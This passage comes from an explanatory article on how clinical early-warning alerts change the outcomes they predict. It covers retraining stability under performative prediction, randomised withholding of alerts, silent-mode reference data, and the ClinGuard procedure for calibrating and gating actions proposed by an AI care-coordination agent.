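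Another model's alerts had a similar effect. The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of specificity when it was trained after a kidney-injury model had gone live. Running both models at once reduced the effective accuracy of each by 1% to 28%. A hospital therefore has to track every alert that could affect an outcome. The losses varied widely with adherence and treatment, which a hospital seldom knows in advance, and the simulations covered only intensive care.

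### When repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, provides a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result when people use it. Retraining chooses the settings with the lowest average error ℓ on the data from the current model:

θ(next) = the θ′ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ′), with z drawn from D(θ)

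A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining is certain to settle on such a model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model:

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift per unit of change in the settings. The loss has a curvature of at least γ, which keeps the best settings well defined, and β limits how sharply its slope can change as the data or settings change. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below one.

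To apply this to the 200 flagged patients, suppose staff treat more of them when the predicted risk is higher, so that

observed risk = 40% − 0.5 × predicted risk

A prediction of 40% leads to an observed risk of 20%, as before. Retraining then gives predictions of 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and settles at 26.7%. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, and here ε is 0.5. If the 0.5 in the formula were 1, the prediction would alternate between 40% and 0% forever. A hard alert threshold can also prevent retraining from settling, because a tiny change in the score can switch treatment on or off for a whole group, which is why the predictions in the table keep alternating.

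A model's predictions can settle at an accurate value while patients do worse. At the stable prediction of 26.7%, about 53 of the 200 patients deteriorate, as predicted. At the original prediction of 40%, only 40 patients (20%) deteriorated, so the model would look badly calibrated on live data. A hospital that judged its model only by accuracy would prefer the stable prediction, even though about 13 more patients deteriorate under it.

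### Withholding alerts at random

A hospital can create the equivalent of a let-through sample by withholding a random share of the alerts. If it withheld 20 of the 200 alerts in the example, about eight of those patients would deteriorate instead of four, and the precision estimate would still have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Withholding 200 alerts would reduce the margin to about 7 points but lead to around 40 preventable deteriorations. If the chance of withholding varies between patients, the hospital can correct for this with inverse-probability weighting.

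A hospital can't reverse organ damage the way a payment company can refund a fraud, so withholding alerts that clearly work is hard to justify. Withholding them is easier to defend when nobody knows whether they help. Of every 1,000 stays flagged by the original Epic model in the 2021 study, only about 26 were sepsis cases that clinicians hadn't treated in time. Withholding the model's alerts would have put few patients at additional risk, and hospitals might have learned sooner that the model contributed little.

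Small benefits take very large samples to detect. If alerts reduced the share of flagged patients who deteriorate from 40% to 20%, a study would need about 80 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a reduction from 12% to 11%, it would need about 16,000 in each group.

A hospital should randomise patients rather than single alerts, because a model that updates its score every 15 minutes would soon send the alert that the hospital had just withheld. Staff also need to know that some alerts are being withheld, or they may take the lack of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe.

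*DEPLOYR* suggests a regression discontinuity design as an alternative that doesn't withhold anything. Researchers compare patients who score just below the threshold with those who score just above it. If 30% of those just below deteriorate but only 18% of those just above do, the alert probably prevents about 12 deteriorations per 100 patients near the threshold. The comparison requires many patients near the threshold, and no other rule can change their care at the same score. It also provides little information about the patients with the highest scores, who may benefit most.

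### Recording treatment and keeping silent data

Every hospital with live alerts should record who saw each alert, when they saw it and what they did next. Without this record, nobody can tell a false alarm from a successful warning. Vaid and colleagues also conclude that hospitals may have to record model use to keep predictive models viable. Lenert and colleagues want models to include treatment explicitly.

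But these records don't replace randomisation, because clinicians choose whom to treat. Suppose they treat 150 of the 200 flagged patients and leave the other 50 untreated because they look well. If six of the 50 deteriorate, the untreated risk seems to be 12%, although the untreated risk for all 200 was 40%. Adjusting for recorded differences doesn't account for factors that nobody recorded, such as something a nurse noticed at the bedside.

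Data from the silent period show the risk without alerts, so a hospital should keep them as a fixed reference for testing new versions. In the example, checking these data before recalibrating the model to 20% would show that the flagged group's risk without alerts was 40%. The reference becomes less reliable as patients, equipment and treatments change. After a change like the new image format in the kidney study, a model could pass a test on the old data but fail on current patients.

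Collecting new silent data is difficult once staff depend on the alerts. Wong and colleagues thought it ideal to run both versions of the Epic model silently at the same time, but the hospitals needed the alerts. A hospital that introduces a new model ward by ward can avoid this problem for a while, because the wards still waiting provide current data without alerts. The hospital should randomize the order of the wards so that the early ones don't differ systematically from the late ones.

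### ClinGuard: returning to silent mode

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that includes a way to return to silent mode. ClinGuard checks actions that an AI agent proposes for coordinating care, such as sending a patient's referral to a nursing facility. It isn't an early-warning model, and no hospital has used it in live care, but the procedure could be adapted for early-warning models.

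Calibration begins in silent mode with a cautious default threshold, such as requiring 90% confidence before the system accepts an inference. After a few hundred cases, clinicians who didn't design the workflow review a sample that includes extra cases near that threshold. The person responsible for the workflow weighs false alarms against misses, chooses a threshold and records the reason. After a further review, the system can go live with a person approving each action. Any major change to the workflow, policies or AI model requires recalibration.

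The threshold also returns to silent mode if a measure of alert fatigue, such as how often staff override the system, exceeds a set limit. Clinicians then have to review new cases before the threshold can go live again. For an early-warning model, the silent period would also provide data on outcomes that alerts haven't altered.

Whether silent mode is safe depends on what it does in each system. When all of ClinGuard is in silent mode, the agent only drafts actions, so people have to carry them out. When a sepsis model is in silent mode, patients lose a warning, which is closer to failing open. A hospital could instead raise the model's alert threshold and keep alerts for the patients at highest risk.

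The override limit also has to suit the base rate. At the precision in the 2026 sepsis study, staff would be right to dismiss 74% to 87% of flagged patients. A 50% limit would therefore keep the model in silent mode permanently, even if the remaining alerts saved lives. A low override rate doesn't prove that alerts are accurate, since staff may accept them by habit.

As with other gates, a few hundred cases give a much less precise estimate of the miss rate than of the false-alarm rate. If 300 cases include 15 that the system should stop and it stops all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%.

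In a bench test on hospital records, ClinGuard approved none of 674 proposals, partly because screening forms and insurance records were missing. The test therefore couldn't show how often the system would wrongly block a complete proposal. Wu and colleagues plan a trial at Duke University's hospitals in which units switch from usual care to the system at random times, each starting in silent mode. Units that haven't switched yet would provide current comparison data, which a hospital loses once every ward has live alerts.
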